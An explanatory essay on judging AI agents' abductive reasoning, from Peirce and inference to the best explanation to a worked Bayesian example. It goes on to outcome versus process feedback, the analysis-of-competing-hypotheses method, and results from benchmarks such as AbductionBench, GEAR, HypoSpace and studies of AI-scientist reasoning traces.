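# Feedback on how AI agents generate and rank competing hypotheses

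## Competing hypotheses and what it means to give feedback on them

When a patient has a fever or a computer system stops working, several explanations usually fit the facts, and somebody has to choose among them before acting. AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as running a command or ordering a test, and that reads the results before deciding what to do next. Each possible explanation it considers for what it has observed is a hypothesis. The people who train and evaluate agents can judge only the explanation an agent settles on, or they can also judge how it got there, including which alternatives it considered, how likely it thought each one was, and what it did to tell them apart. Judging the process as well costs more money, and it is not clear that the extra expense is worthwhile.

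### Abduction, from Peirce to the best explanation

Philosophers call the step from observations to an explanation abductive reasoning, or abduction. The term comes from the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces his three-line form of the inference: a surprising fact, C, is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Peirce deliberately kept the conclusion weak. He saw abduction as a way to find a hypothesis worth testing, deduction as a way to work out what else would follow from it, and induction as a way to judge whether it holds.

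Peirce claimed that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis A already appears in the second line of the schema, so anyone who reasons this way must have thought of A beforehand. The schema may help a reasoner pick out the hypotheses that deserve a test, but it does not explain where they come from.

Most philosophers today use "abduction" for a later stage of inquiry, when someone decides what to believe. In 1965 Gilbert Harman called this inference to the best explanation, in which one infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any competing hypothesis would. Several hypotheses will generally explain the evidence, Harman observes in a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, so a reasoner has to be able to reject the others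 first. Peter Lipton later described two stages, in which a reasoner produces a short list of plausible candidates and then picks the best. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, calls these stages *generation* and *selection*. The distinction matters because researchers have used "abductive" for different tasks. Some ask a model to write its own explanation, while others ask it only to choose between explanations they supply.

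The division matters because a comparison can only be as good as the list of hypotheses. The winner beats only the hypotheses that somebody happened to think of, and the true one may not be among them. Bas van Fraassen called this problem "the best of a bad lot", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) discusses it at length. Adding a catch-all, "none of the above", ensures that the list contains the truth, but a catch-all makes no definite predictions, so it is hard to say how well it explains anything. Lipton and Alan Musgrave would accept the winner only if it is also a good enough explanation, though nobody has a settled criterion for that. Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the winner is closer to the truth than its rivals. Tania Lombrozo found that in some situations people grossly overrate the probability of simple explanations, so an explanation's appeal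 is a poor substitute for an estimate of how likely it is.

### A failed job and five things to judge

Suppose engineers ask an agent why a nightly data job failed at 2 a.m. The agent has three hypotheses: a database lock blocked the job (probability 0.6), the job's login credential had expired (0.3), or a faulty deployment the evening before had broken the code (0.1). These invented numbers are prior probabilities, the agent's estimates before it reads any logs. They sum to 1, so the agent has left no room for a fourth cause. A more careful agent would reserve some probability for an unlisted cause, but would then face the difficulty with catch-all hypotheses.

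The agent does five things with these hypotheses, and a judge could mark each of them separately.

| Activity | In the failed-job case | What a judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Proposing the three causes | Whether the true cause is among them |
| Selection | Naming one cause as the answer | Whether it is the true cause |
| Ranking | Ordering the causes and attaching 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | How high the true cause stands, and whether the probabilities can be trusted |
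| Testing | Reading the login records, rather than confirming once more that the output file is missing | Whether the expected result differs between the hypotheses |
| Revision | Changing the probabilities after reading the records | Whether they moved in the right direction and by the right amount |

The missing output file doesn't help the agent choose between the three causes, because all of them would produce it. The login records are more useful. Suppose they show a refused login in 90% of cases where the credential has expired, 5% where the database has locked, and 10% where the deployment was faulty. The agent checks the records and finds a refused login. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies each prior by the probability of that finding under the hypothesis, which gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the lock, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the credential and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the deployment. It then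 divides each result by their sum, 0.31, to get revised probabilities of 0.10 for the lock, 0.87 for the credential and 0.03 for the deployment, so the expired credential replaces the lock as the most likely cause.

An agent can do well on one row of the table and badly on another. It may list all three causes but keep blaming the lock after seeing the refused login. Or it may revise its hypotheses faultlessly but never have listed the credential among them.

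### Kinds of feedback

Much agent training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more frequent. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has to pass a test, that program can be the grader, and the reward is typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This is outcome feedback, which depends only on the final answer or result.

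Process feedback is based on the steps the agent took to reach its answer. The grader reads the trace, the written record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, and may give credit for considering a second cause or deduct it for ignoring a log entry. People cannot read millions of traces, so developers often collect a limited number of human or automated judgements and train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score final answers or single steps, but it will reproduce the original judges' consistent mistakes.

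An agent's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the hypotheses to which it gives 0.6 turn out to be true. Developers can use scoring formulas such as the Brier score to reward an agent for stating honest probabilities. But an agent can be well calibrated without investigating any individual failure. If locks, credentials and deployments cause 60%, 30% and 10% of failures, an agent that gives those three probabilities every night without opening a log is perfectly calibrated.

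### Two agents with the same answer

Suppose the expired credential is the true cause. One agent lists the three causes, reads the login records, assigns the credential a probability of 0.87 and reports it. Another agent finds an old support ticket about an expired credential among its files and reports the same cause without checking anything. A program that compares each answer with the true cause gives both agents a reward of 1. Training on that night's reward alone will therefore encourage the guess and the investigation equally.

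Outcome feedback can sometimes separate them. Over 100 nights with the probabilities above, an agent that always blames the credential is right about 30 times. An agent that reads the login records, blames the credential when it finds a refused login and blames the lock otherwise is right about 84 times (27 nights with an expired credential and 57 with a lock). Over many training attempts, this kind of luck averages out if the cases are varied enough, but not if they come from a month in which credentials kept expiring.

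### Whether to judge the process

Rare causes are one reason to assess more than the agent's first answer. Even the agent that scores 84 never gives the deployment as its first answer, because when there is no refused login the lock stays well ahead, at 0.83 to 0.13. The agent is therefore wrong on the ten nights in a hundred when the deployment is at fault. A reward for the first answer alone is the same whether the agent lists the deployment second or omits it, but the engineer who takes over in the morning would want to see it listed.

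Errors are also easier to fix when someone can find them. A score of 0 for a wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent never thought of the right cause, ranked it too low, or misread the log. Probabilities are also useful for deciding when the agent can act alone. The company might let it renew a credential by itself whenever it is at least 85% sure, and wake an engineer otherwise. This only works if answers the agent gives a probability of 85% are right about 85% of the time.

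In other investigations, nobody knows the answer yet. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this stage. In one example, a server suddenly produces a run of errors and the logs are fragmentary. A capable model should propose several causes worth checking, such as a memory leak, before anyone has confirmed one. An outcome reward would have to wait for that confirmation, but a judge can already assess whether the hypotheses fit the facts and differ from one another.

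A model's record of right answers may not reveal much about its reasoning. Salimi and colleagues warn that higher accuracy on abductive benchmarks does not necessarily mean that a model is inferring explanations. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), an evaluation of 14 frontier language models, found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular conclusion. This is only indirect evidence for the value of judging the process, because it concerns pressure rather than how models weigh alternatives. Still, a developer who chose a model on accuracy alone could end up with one that is more easily swayed.

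However, judging the trace takes more work than checking the final answer. A script can check the answer, but an engineer has to read the whole trace and decide whether opening the login records made sense at that point, and a second engineer may disagree. The steps a model writes down also may not be the ones that produced its answer. And often people only need the right answer. If renewing a credential takes a minute and does no harm, they don't need an explanation of the two causes the agent rejected. This argument is weaker when the remedy is expensive or hard to undo, or when the check on the outcome is unreliable. For example, a job that runs after someone renews the credential may have run because the lock had cleared in the meantime.

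A less obvious objection is that whoever rewards a process has to know which process is good. Even Bayes' rule may not be a safe standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach in which explanatory considerations led people to depart from the rule. It also reports a later analysis by Douven in which the participants who gave those considerations more weight tended to be more accurate. A grader who took off marks for every departure would therefore have penalised some of the more accurate participants.

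### What people do, and whether it helps

Some professions have long had procedures for considering several explanations at once. In differential diagnosis, a physician lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms and orders tests whose results should differ depending on which condition the patient has. A rare condition can rank high on the list because missing it would be fatal, so the ranking doesn't depend on probability alone.

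Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the "analysis of competing hypotheses" (ACH) to help intelligence analysts counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for a hypothesis one already holds. According to Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, most analysts pick the answer they suspect, look for support and stop when they find it, without noticing that the same evidence fits the other explanations equally well. Evidence is *diagnostic* when it changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, which strongly suggests that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

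ACH has eight steps. A group of analysts with different outlooks lists the possible hypotheses, then the evidence and arguments for and against each, including expected events that did not happen. The analysts draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They work row by row, checking whether each item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and delete items that do not help distinguish between the hypotheses. They then read down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is provisionally the most likely, and marks in favour count for far less. Finally, they ask how much their conclusion depends on a few critical items, report the likelihood of every hypothesis and name future events that would signal a change. Heuer also wants analysts to keep a hypothesis that lacks support until something disproves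 it.

The procedure offers no guidance on prior probabilities. In the failed-job case, before anyone opens the login records, the missing output file fits all three causes, so no column has a mark against it. The matrix therefore shows a three-way tie, even though the agent had given the causes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Heuer called ACH a proven process. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found little research to support that belief and ran a randomised test with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Half had a half-day of ACH training and then used the method, while the other half worked as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in every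 tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule makes the Conda tribe the most likely at 46%, ahead of the larger Dengo tribe at 31%. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) and eight of 24 untrained analysts (33%) chose the Conda.

The training did change how people worked. Eighty per cent of the trained group considered how diagnostic the evidence was, compared with 32% of the untrained group. But only 12% of the trained group used the tribes' population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained group, and nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. None of the 16 untrained analysts for whom that comparison was possible did this.

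With only fifty people and one task, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Fourteen of the untrained analysts also drew an ACH-style matrix unprompted, which weakened the contrast between the groups. The task supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of more hypotheses, something Heuer believed they do rather badly. Dhami and colleagues expect the method to do worse on real, less clear-cut problems. That is plausible for weighing evidence but less clearly so for generating hypotheses. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, faults Heuer's approach for treating analytic failure as a psychological problem and neglecting errors of inference.

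The experiment complicates the case for rewarding an agent's process, because the trained analysts would have scored higher on a checklist about matrices and diagnostic evidence but were right no more often. Across both groups, consistency was associated with accuracy: four of the five analysts who applied their scoring rule the same way throughout chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who did not, though five people is a very small sample. When Zhong and colleagues equipped language models with structured analytic skills for proposing hypotheses, the effects were mixed and depended on the model.

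## How abductive reasoning benchmarks score generation, selection and revision

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Abductive benchmarks may test selection or generation, and a few test revision by releasing the evidence in stages and recording whether the model changes its answer. The same model can score well on one of these tasks and poorly on another.

Many of the best-known benchmarks predate 2025, and their original papers report scores for models that are now outdated. In *AbductionBench* (2026), Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues ran eight recent language models on 27 existing datasets using the same procedure. The models were GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash, three sizes of Gemma 4 and three sizes of Qwen 3.5. In 21 of the datasets the evidence is static, so the model has all of it from the start. In five it is interactive, so the model's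 questions or actions determine what it sees next. In the remaining dataset it is passive, arriving in a fixed order that the model can't influence. Salimi is also the first author of a survey of abductive reasoning.

On the static datasets, each model attempted each problem three times when asked for a direct answer and three times when asked to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). The team drew only 50 problems from each dataset, so the 95% margin of error for a model that gets half of them right is about ±14 percentage points. Repeating the same problems does little to shrink that margin.

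### Choosing an explanation and writing one

Each item in ART, a dataset from 2020, gives the beginning and end of a very short story, and the model has to explain what happened in between. In one item, the narrator's wife has a public holiday off, and later the couple spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The model chooses whether they spent the day cycling at a lake or had no time to do anything. The score is the share of items on which it picks the option marked correct, so guessing earns about 50%. In a second version of ART, the model gets no options and writes the explanation itself. The e-CARE dataset, which covers everyday causes and effects, also has a two-choice task and a writing task.

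Free text is harder to mark, so AbductionBench uses another language model, gpt-oss-120b, as a judge. The judge compares the model's explanation with a reference explanation and returns 1 if both give the same underlying cause, even in different words, and 0 otherwise.

On ART, models average 84.5% when they choose an explanation and 38.2% when they write one. On e-CARE, the average falls from 82.8% for choosing to 47.5% for writing. These averages include the smallest models. The best models choose very well, and Gemini-3.8-Flash picks the right ART explanation 94% of the time when it answers directly.

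Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one. That is probably right, but the marking accounts for some of the gap. A model that knew the answer to 69% of the ART items and guessed the rest would score about 84.5%, so the fair starting point for the comparison is nearer 69% than 84.5%. Marking against a single reference explanation is a bigger problem. Hiking or moving furniture all day would each explain why the couple spent the evening on the couch, but if the reference is the cycling trip, both answers get 0. A score of 38.2% therefore shows how often models matched the annotator's explanation, and they presumably write a plausible one more often than that. The e-CARE comparison also sets two different questions against each other, because the published version of the writing task gives the model a cause and its effect and asks it to explain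 the link between them, not to decide which cause is right.

UNcommonsense (2024) consists entirely of writing tasks in which the model explains an unusual situation. Despite the unusual situations, it does not appear to be harder than ART. The average score is 60.7%, and GPT-5.6-Luna scores 78.7% with or without written reasoning. This may be because an odd outcome rules out most everyday explanations, so the model and the annotator are more likely to arrive at the same one.

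AbductionBench also ran a version of the selection tasks in which the model can pick more than one option and gets credit only for exactly the right set. Scores fell by 10.6 points on average, by about 4 for the largest Qwen model and by 27.7 for the smallest. A model can pick a single winner just by ranking the options, but in this version it also has to decide whether each one is good enough to accept. Lipton and Musgrave wanted to add the same requirement to inference to the best explanation.

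Chain-of-thought prompting helped most where the model had to derive the explanation from a series of premises. On NeuLR, a dataset of logical problems, it raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 13.3% to 68.0%. It often lowered scores on open-ended writing, and the smallest Qwen model dropped from 34.7% to 18.7% on UNcommonsense. The Qwen figures are less reliable than the others because those models often failed to finish their reasoning in the required format, and the scores cover only the completed attempts.

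### Long detective cases

The True Detective benchmark gives the model an entire mystery story and a list of suspects, and checks whether it names the culprit. When Maksym Del and Mark Fishel released it in 2023, they called it undoable for GPT-3 and challenging for GPT-4. Gemini-3.8-Flash now scores 73.3%.

A model that chooses well between short explanations may still do badly on long cases. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial decision system that picks an option and attaches probabilities but writes no text. Jev scored 86.7% on ART, above most of the small language models, but only 36.0% on True Detective, where the sample cases have four suspects and guessing would score 25%. The long cases seem to be hard mostly because they require combining many scattered clues.

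In one story, a customer is last seen alive in a department store at 10:36 and found stabbed in a fitting room at 11:10. Justin Tanner enters the fitting rooms at 10:45 and leaves the department at 11:04. Ed Puckett has left the fitting rooms by 10:25. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote that Justin was a likely suspect but gave Ed as its final answer. The judge marked three of its four reasoning steps as helpful, but the model didn't establish or rule out a suspect in any of them. Its final-answer score was 0, the same score it would get if it had never identified Justin as a suspect.

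Salimi and colleagues also present a case of the opposite kind, from the MuSR dataset. Gemini-3.8-Flash correctly names Clara as the murderer, although its last reasoning step is about the other suspect, Homer. In that step, the model notes that nothing in the story places Homer at the scene, which is a good reason to choose Clara. Yet the judge marked the step as harmful, and the researchers call the answer disconnected from the reasoning. The example may be better evidence of a fault in the judge than in the model.

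### Scoring a set of hypotheses

In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) evaluate hypotheses without a reference answer. They give the model one to four input-output pairs and ask for a hypothesis in the form of a short program that turns each input into its output. The model must then keep writing different programs that also fit the pairs until it has failed three times. A program counts as a failure if it doesn't run, if it contradicts one of the pairs, or if at least 80% of its predictions repeat those of earlier programs.

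Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. The rule might be to reverse the digits, to divide the number by itself, or to always return 1. The input 12 separates the first rule, which gives 21, from the other two, which give 1.

GEAR scores such a set of hypotheses in three ways:

- **Consistency** is the share of hypotheses that reproduce every pair the model saw.
- **Generalisability** is the share of a large common set of inputs, S, for which a hypothesis gives any output at all. Nobody checks whether the output is right. Dividing a number by itself loses a little here, because it gives no answer for 0.
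- **Diversity** depends on how far the predictions differ, and GEAR measures it in two ways. The first, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input. The second, β, compares hypotheses two at a time. For each pair it takes 1 minus the number of predictions they share divided by the number of distinct predictions they make between them, and then it averages over all pairs.

For example, let S contain the inputs 0, 1 and 2. One hypothesis predicts the outputs 1, 2 and 3, and another predicts 1, 2 and 2. Together they make four distinct predictions for three inputs, so γ is 4/3. They share two of the four, so β is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Two differently worded programs that always give the same outputs would get a γ of 1 and a β of 0, so a model can't raise these scores by rephrasing.

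He and colleagues collected 50,340 hypotheses from nine models. About 35% (17,835) were consistent, and 28,159 contradicted at least one pair that the model had just been shown. Larger models did not reliably produce more diverse hypotheses. The newest of the nine models date from early 2025, so current models may well do better on consistency.

They also estimate that a conventional benchmark would mark about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. Many of these hypotheses do fail on further examples, but the model was not given those examples. It could not have determined which hypotheses would fit them, so scoring against a single reference answer partly rewards luck.

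GEAR needs hypotheses that a computer can execute. A hypothesis such as an expired credential or pneumonia can't be run on thousands of inputs to produce definite outputs, and He and colleagues acknowledge that handling hypotheses in ordinary language would require much better tools for working out what each one predicts.

### When every valid hypothesis is known

GEAR can measure how much a model's hypotheses differ, but not how many good ones it missed. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses problems small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis. In one type, the model is given the effects of disturbing single points in a hidden network, for instance that disturbing C affected B. It must then propose a set of arrows between the points that would produce those effects, and there are usually many valid sets. In the other two types, the model must propose stacks of blocks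 that match a view from above, or logical rules that link parents' traits to an outcome.

The model normally makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses. *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit the observations, *uniqueness* is the share that don't repeat an earlier one, and *recovery* is the share of all valid hypotheses that the model found. Suppose four networks are valid and the model proposes the first, the first again, the second, and one that doesn't fit. Validity and uniqueness are both 3/4, but recovery is 2/4.

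GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found nearly all the valid solutions to the smaller network and block problems. Chen and colleagues then gave the same models problems with 160 valid networks or 125 valid stacks. The models found between 57.7% and 79.2% of these, and the drop was entirely due to repeated proposals. Every proposal was still valid, so an ordinary accuracy score would have stayed at 100%.

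A model that samples hypotheses independently can be expected to repeat some of them. If it proposes a given hypothesis with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the hypothesis appears at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected recovery is the average of this chance over all the valid hypotheses. A sampler that chose uniformly at random among 160 networks would therefore find only about 63% of them in 160 attempts. The models scored from slightly below that level to moderately above it, even though their input included their earlier proposals, so they could in principle have avoided every repeat.

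Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to "peaked" distributions, in which a few favourite hypotheses take up most of the attempts. If ten favourites took up 95% of attempts, a model making 160 independent attempts would find on average at most 10 + 160 × 0.05 = 18 of the 160 networks, or 11%. Further attempts would raise that share slowly. In an experiment on the hardest logical rules, tripling the number of attempts raised recovery by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but lowered it by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Making the output more random didn't reliably help either.

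The models also preferred simple hypotheses. In one comparison on the logical rules, none of the seven models found any valid rule with more than three operators. Chen and colleagues then asked for rules at each level of complexity in turn, dividing the attempts according to how many valid rules existed at each level, a number nobody would know in a real investigation. Overall recovery rose for four models and fell for three, with DeepSeek-R1 dropping from 25.6% to 6.4%.

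All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and I know of no reason to treat the percentages as current.

 

A low recovery score matters most when a missed hypothesis would be costly.

### Evidence that arrives in stages

The static benchmarks never require a model to decide what to find out next or to reconsider an earlier answer. Six AbductionBench datasets require one or the other. The scores below are percentages of correct final answers.

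| Dataset | What the model does | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQDx | Questions a simulated patient and gives a diagnosis | 28.8 | 40.0 |
| Med-Inquire | Investigates a clinical case and gives a diagnosis | 17.5 | 44.0 |
| VivaBench | Works through a case as in an oral medical examination | 34.2 | 58.0 |
| DDXPlus | Asks about a recorded patient and chooses one diagnosis | 32.5 | 44.0 |
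| Cloud-OpsBench | Consults recorded tool outputs and names the faulty component and type of fault | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| AthenaBench | Names the group behind a cyberattack after each batch of evidence | 19.8 | 44.0 |

In the five interactive datasets, a judge marked each question or action as relevant or irrelevant to the correct answer. Only 35% of episodes began with a relevant step, and those ended correctly 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. A relevant first step may help the model reach the correct answer, or both may depend on how well the model interpreted the case at the start. The share of relevant steps also fell as episodes went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, though the longest episodes tend to be the hardest.

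In AthenaBench, the passive test, each case contains 15 to 25 items of evidence about malicious activity, such as the attacker's motives, techniques and past incidents. The model receives them over four to six turns, usually four at a time, and names one group after each turn. It can look back at all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers.

Eight models each worked through 50 cases, for a total of 400 episodes. In 78.5% of them, the model named the same culprit at every turn. Seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. The published scores imply that about 326 episodes began with a wrong answer, so the models corrected roughly 2% of those after seeing later evidence. Changing answers more often did not in itself help, since the smallest Qwen model changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and was never right.

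Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation and fail to update it, but the results also fit other explanations. A model that knows little about the group responsible can't name it, however much evidence it sees. The early items may also be the most informative, leaving little reason to change the answer later. And because the test records only the group's name, it would show no change if a model went from 40% to 70% confidence in the same group, even though the model had revised its beliefs, perhaps correctly. To tell these possibilities apart, or to reward revision, researchers would need to know how far each batch of evidence should shift the probabilities.

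The scores may also understate what the models can do in practice, where they might use extended reasoning. The team switched off built-in reasoning in all six datasets for every model except Gemini-3.8-Flash, which they could only set to minimum reasoning. They ran each episode once because of the cost, and a second run could move individual results by several points.

### What distinguishes correct traces

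For the static tasks, Salimi and colleagues also compared the written reasoning behind correct and incorrect answers from Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-5.6-Luna and the largest Gemma model. A judge divided each piece of reasoning into steps and marked it on several features. The largest differences were in whether steps were helpful and whether the correct answer stayed under consideration. The judge needed the correct answer to mark these two features, so they partly measure whether the model answered correctly.

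Other features don't depend on knowing the answer. In correct traces, the model used more of the available observations (0.72 against 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1) and compared hypotheses more exhaustively (0.62 against 0.52). The exhaustiveness score is the number of times the model weighs hypotheses against each other, divided by the number of possible pairs. The hypotheses in correct traces were less diverse, however (0.59 against 0.70). The judge scores diversity in generation tasks, giving a trace 1 if its hypotheses are meaningfully different and 0 if they are variations on one idea or there is only one.

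This counts against rewarding diversity for its own sake. On these data, rewarding the diversity mark would have favoured the traces that were more often wrong. The agent investigating the failed job could also earn the reward without opening any logs, by adding a power cut and sabotage to its list.

But hard problems could produce both diverse hypotheses and mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that diversity causes mistakes. An agent may correctly name one cause when the logs clearly show a refused login, but try four different ideas and still be wrong when the logs are ambiguous. Limiting it to fewer ideas would not resolve that ambiguity.

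The comparison score has a similar problem. In generation tasks, the number of possible pairs depends on how many hypotheses the model raised. Two comparisons among three hypotheses give 2/3, while two among five give 2/10. A trace with few hypotheses will therefore tend to score high on exhaustiveness and low on diversity, even if the model compared them no more carefully. In a two-option task such as ART, a single comparison is enough for the full score. If the averages pool ART with longer mysteries, as they appear to, some of the difference may only reflect that ART is easier.

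He and colleagues report a contrasting result. They took pairs of hypotheses that fitted the visible examples and scored each one on generalisability and on how much diversity it added to a small starting set. In most settings, the hypothesis with the higher score was more likely to fit hidden examples as well. However, they had discarded any starting set containing a hypothesis that passed the hidden test. Any hypothesis that passed therefore had to differ from everything in the starting set, which favours the diversity score.

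The two findings are compatible, because GEAR measures diversity only among hypotheses that fit the evidence, while the AbductionBench judge counts any hypotheses that differ. Variety among hypotheses that fit may be useful even if variety in general is not. An experiment could test this by giving a model the same problems and varying only how many distinct, evidence-consistent hypotheses it must consider before answering.

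Such an experiment would also need a judge whose scores people can trust. Salimi and colleagues checked random samples of their judge's output and revised its instructions, but they have not published full figures on how often it agrees with human markers. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how meaningful a difference of 0.1 in comparison or diversity is.

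## What the reasoning traces of AI scientist agents show

An AI scientist agent starts with a research question and a set of tools, such as simulations or laboratory measurements, and has to gather its own evidence, which can take dozens of steps. The agent's reasoning traces are a much fuller record than the short pieces of reasoning AbductionBench collects, and researchers can search them for the habits that process feedback is supposed to encourage.

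### How an agent decides which hypotheses deserve attention

An agent with twenty hypotheses and time for five experiments needs to rank the hypotheses. One option is a pairwise contest, in which a language model reads two hypotheses, argues the merits of each and picks a winner. The hypotheses that win most often over many contests rank highest. This method requires no experiments, but it favors whatever the judging model rates as convincing. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, make a similar criticism of Co-Scientist, a system for biomedical research. They object that it ranks hypotheses by argument, which doesn't produce a degree of belief that evidence can raise or lower.

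AutoDiscovery, which Agarwal and colleagues presented in 2025, uses Bayesian surprise instead. This is the size of the shift in a model's belief once it has seen the evidence. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single hypothesis whose probability goes from p to q, the surprise in bits is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In the failed-job case, the refused login raised the probability of an expired credential from 0.3 to 0.87, which is a surprise of about 1 bit. A further check that raised it from 0.87 to 0.95 would add only 0.05 bits.

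An agent that follows this signal will look for results that change its beliefs, which makes sense if the aim is to learn something new. But the score depends heavily on the model's initial belief. If the model gave a well-known fact a probability of 0.02, then raised it to 0.95 after finding strong evidence, the score would be about 5 bits, even though the fact is new only to the model. A bug in the analysis code can also shift the belief as much as a real effect would. And a careful replication of an important result scores almost nothing if the model already believed it.

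### Labelling the steps of a trace

Neither signal shows whether an agent uses its evidence. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this in more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. Four mostly require an agent to carry out a known procedure correctly: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a program to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require competing hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the metal ions in a solution, and inferring a hidden network of resistors from measurements between its points. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

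The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran in two scaffolds, which are programs that format the model's prompts, run the tools it calls and return the results. In the ReAct scaffold, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text. The other scaffold uses a structured interface for tool calls.

Agents did well on some of the procedural tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built every catalytic surface correctly, but it was less reliable at identifying ions. In the ReAct scaffold, it identified them in 60% of runs when there were three to five common candidates, and in 28% when there were 15 or more, some of which react in similar ways.

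To study the reasoning behind these scores, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn traces into graphs. It first labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement about the evidence, or a commitment to an answer. In a second pass, it linked the steps with relations such as "this test addresses that hypothesis" or "this evidence contradicts it". The paper also lists belief updates as steps, but in the labelling instructions an update is a link from an older hypothesis to its revised version.

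In the failed-job case, the hypothesis that a lock blocked the job might link to a test, such as reading the login records. That test would link to evidence of a refused login, which contradicts the hypothesis. If the agent then blames the credential instead, an update link joins the two hypotheses. The researchers searched the graphs for patterns like this one and for breakdowns, where a link that should be there is missing. The table gives the percentage of traces with each pattern.

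| Pattern | What the graph contains | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | A result that no later step uses | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no link to a test | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No belief update | No revised hypothesis anywhere in the trace | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Refutation-driven revision | Evidence that leads to a revised hypothesis | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
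| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

Ríos-García and colleagues also found little sign that agents adapt their reasoning to the task. Convergent evidence appeared in no more than 10% of traces in any group of domains, including the hypothesis-driven ones, where it should help most. Untested claims were more common in those domains, at 63%.

### What the percentages mean

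The 68% in the first row is the share of traces in which an agent ignores evidence at least once, not the share of evidence ignored. An agent that neglects one measurement out of forty counts the same as one that neglects them all. Agents that gather more evidence also have more chances to leave some unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored best overall and tended to make the most tool calls, also has the highest rate of ignored evidence.

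The labelling rules probably inflate the rate further, because they count every tool response as evidence, even when the agent has only copied a file. This may help explain why ignored evidence is more common in the procedural domains (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven domains (60%). A trace without a belief update also isn't necessarily bad, since an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise.

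The researchers found unrepaired contradictions, which are harder to excuse, in 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces and 24% of GPT-4o's. In one case, Claude proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed only three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

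Another example shows why labelling can be difficult. Claude used a tool to look up molecules with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received 20 candidates, including the right one. It mentioned the list twice and wrote that it would focus on the candidates with a methyl ester group. It then simulated methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which can't have been on the list because it has only 16 carbon atoms. The labelling model found no sign that Claude had used the list, which is fair, but a grader who looked only for mentions of the list would have credited Claude with using it.

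The percentages come from a sample of apparently 626 traces from the ReAct scaffold, far fewer than the 25,000 runs. Three experts checked the model's labels on 25 of these traces. They accepted 95.7% of the labels and agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.067. Kappa is unreliable when nearly every item falls into one category, and the experts marked almost every label correct, so Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted version, which comes to 0.853. Still, the low kappa means that the experts seldom agreed on which labels were wrong.

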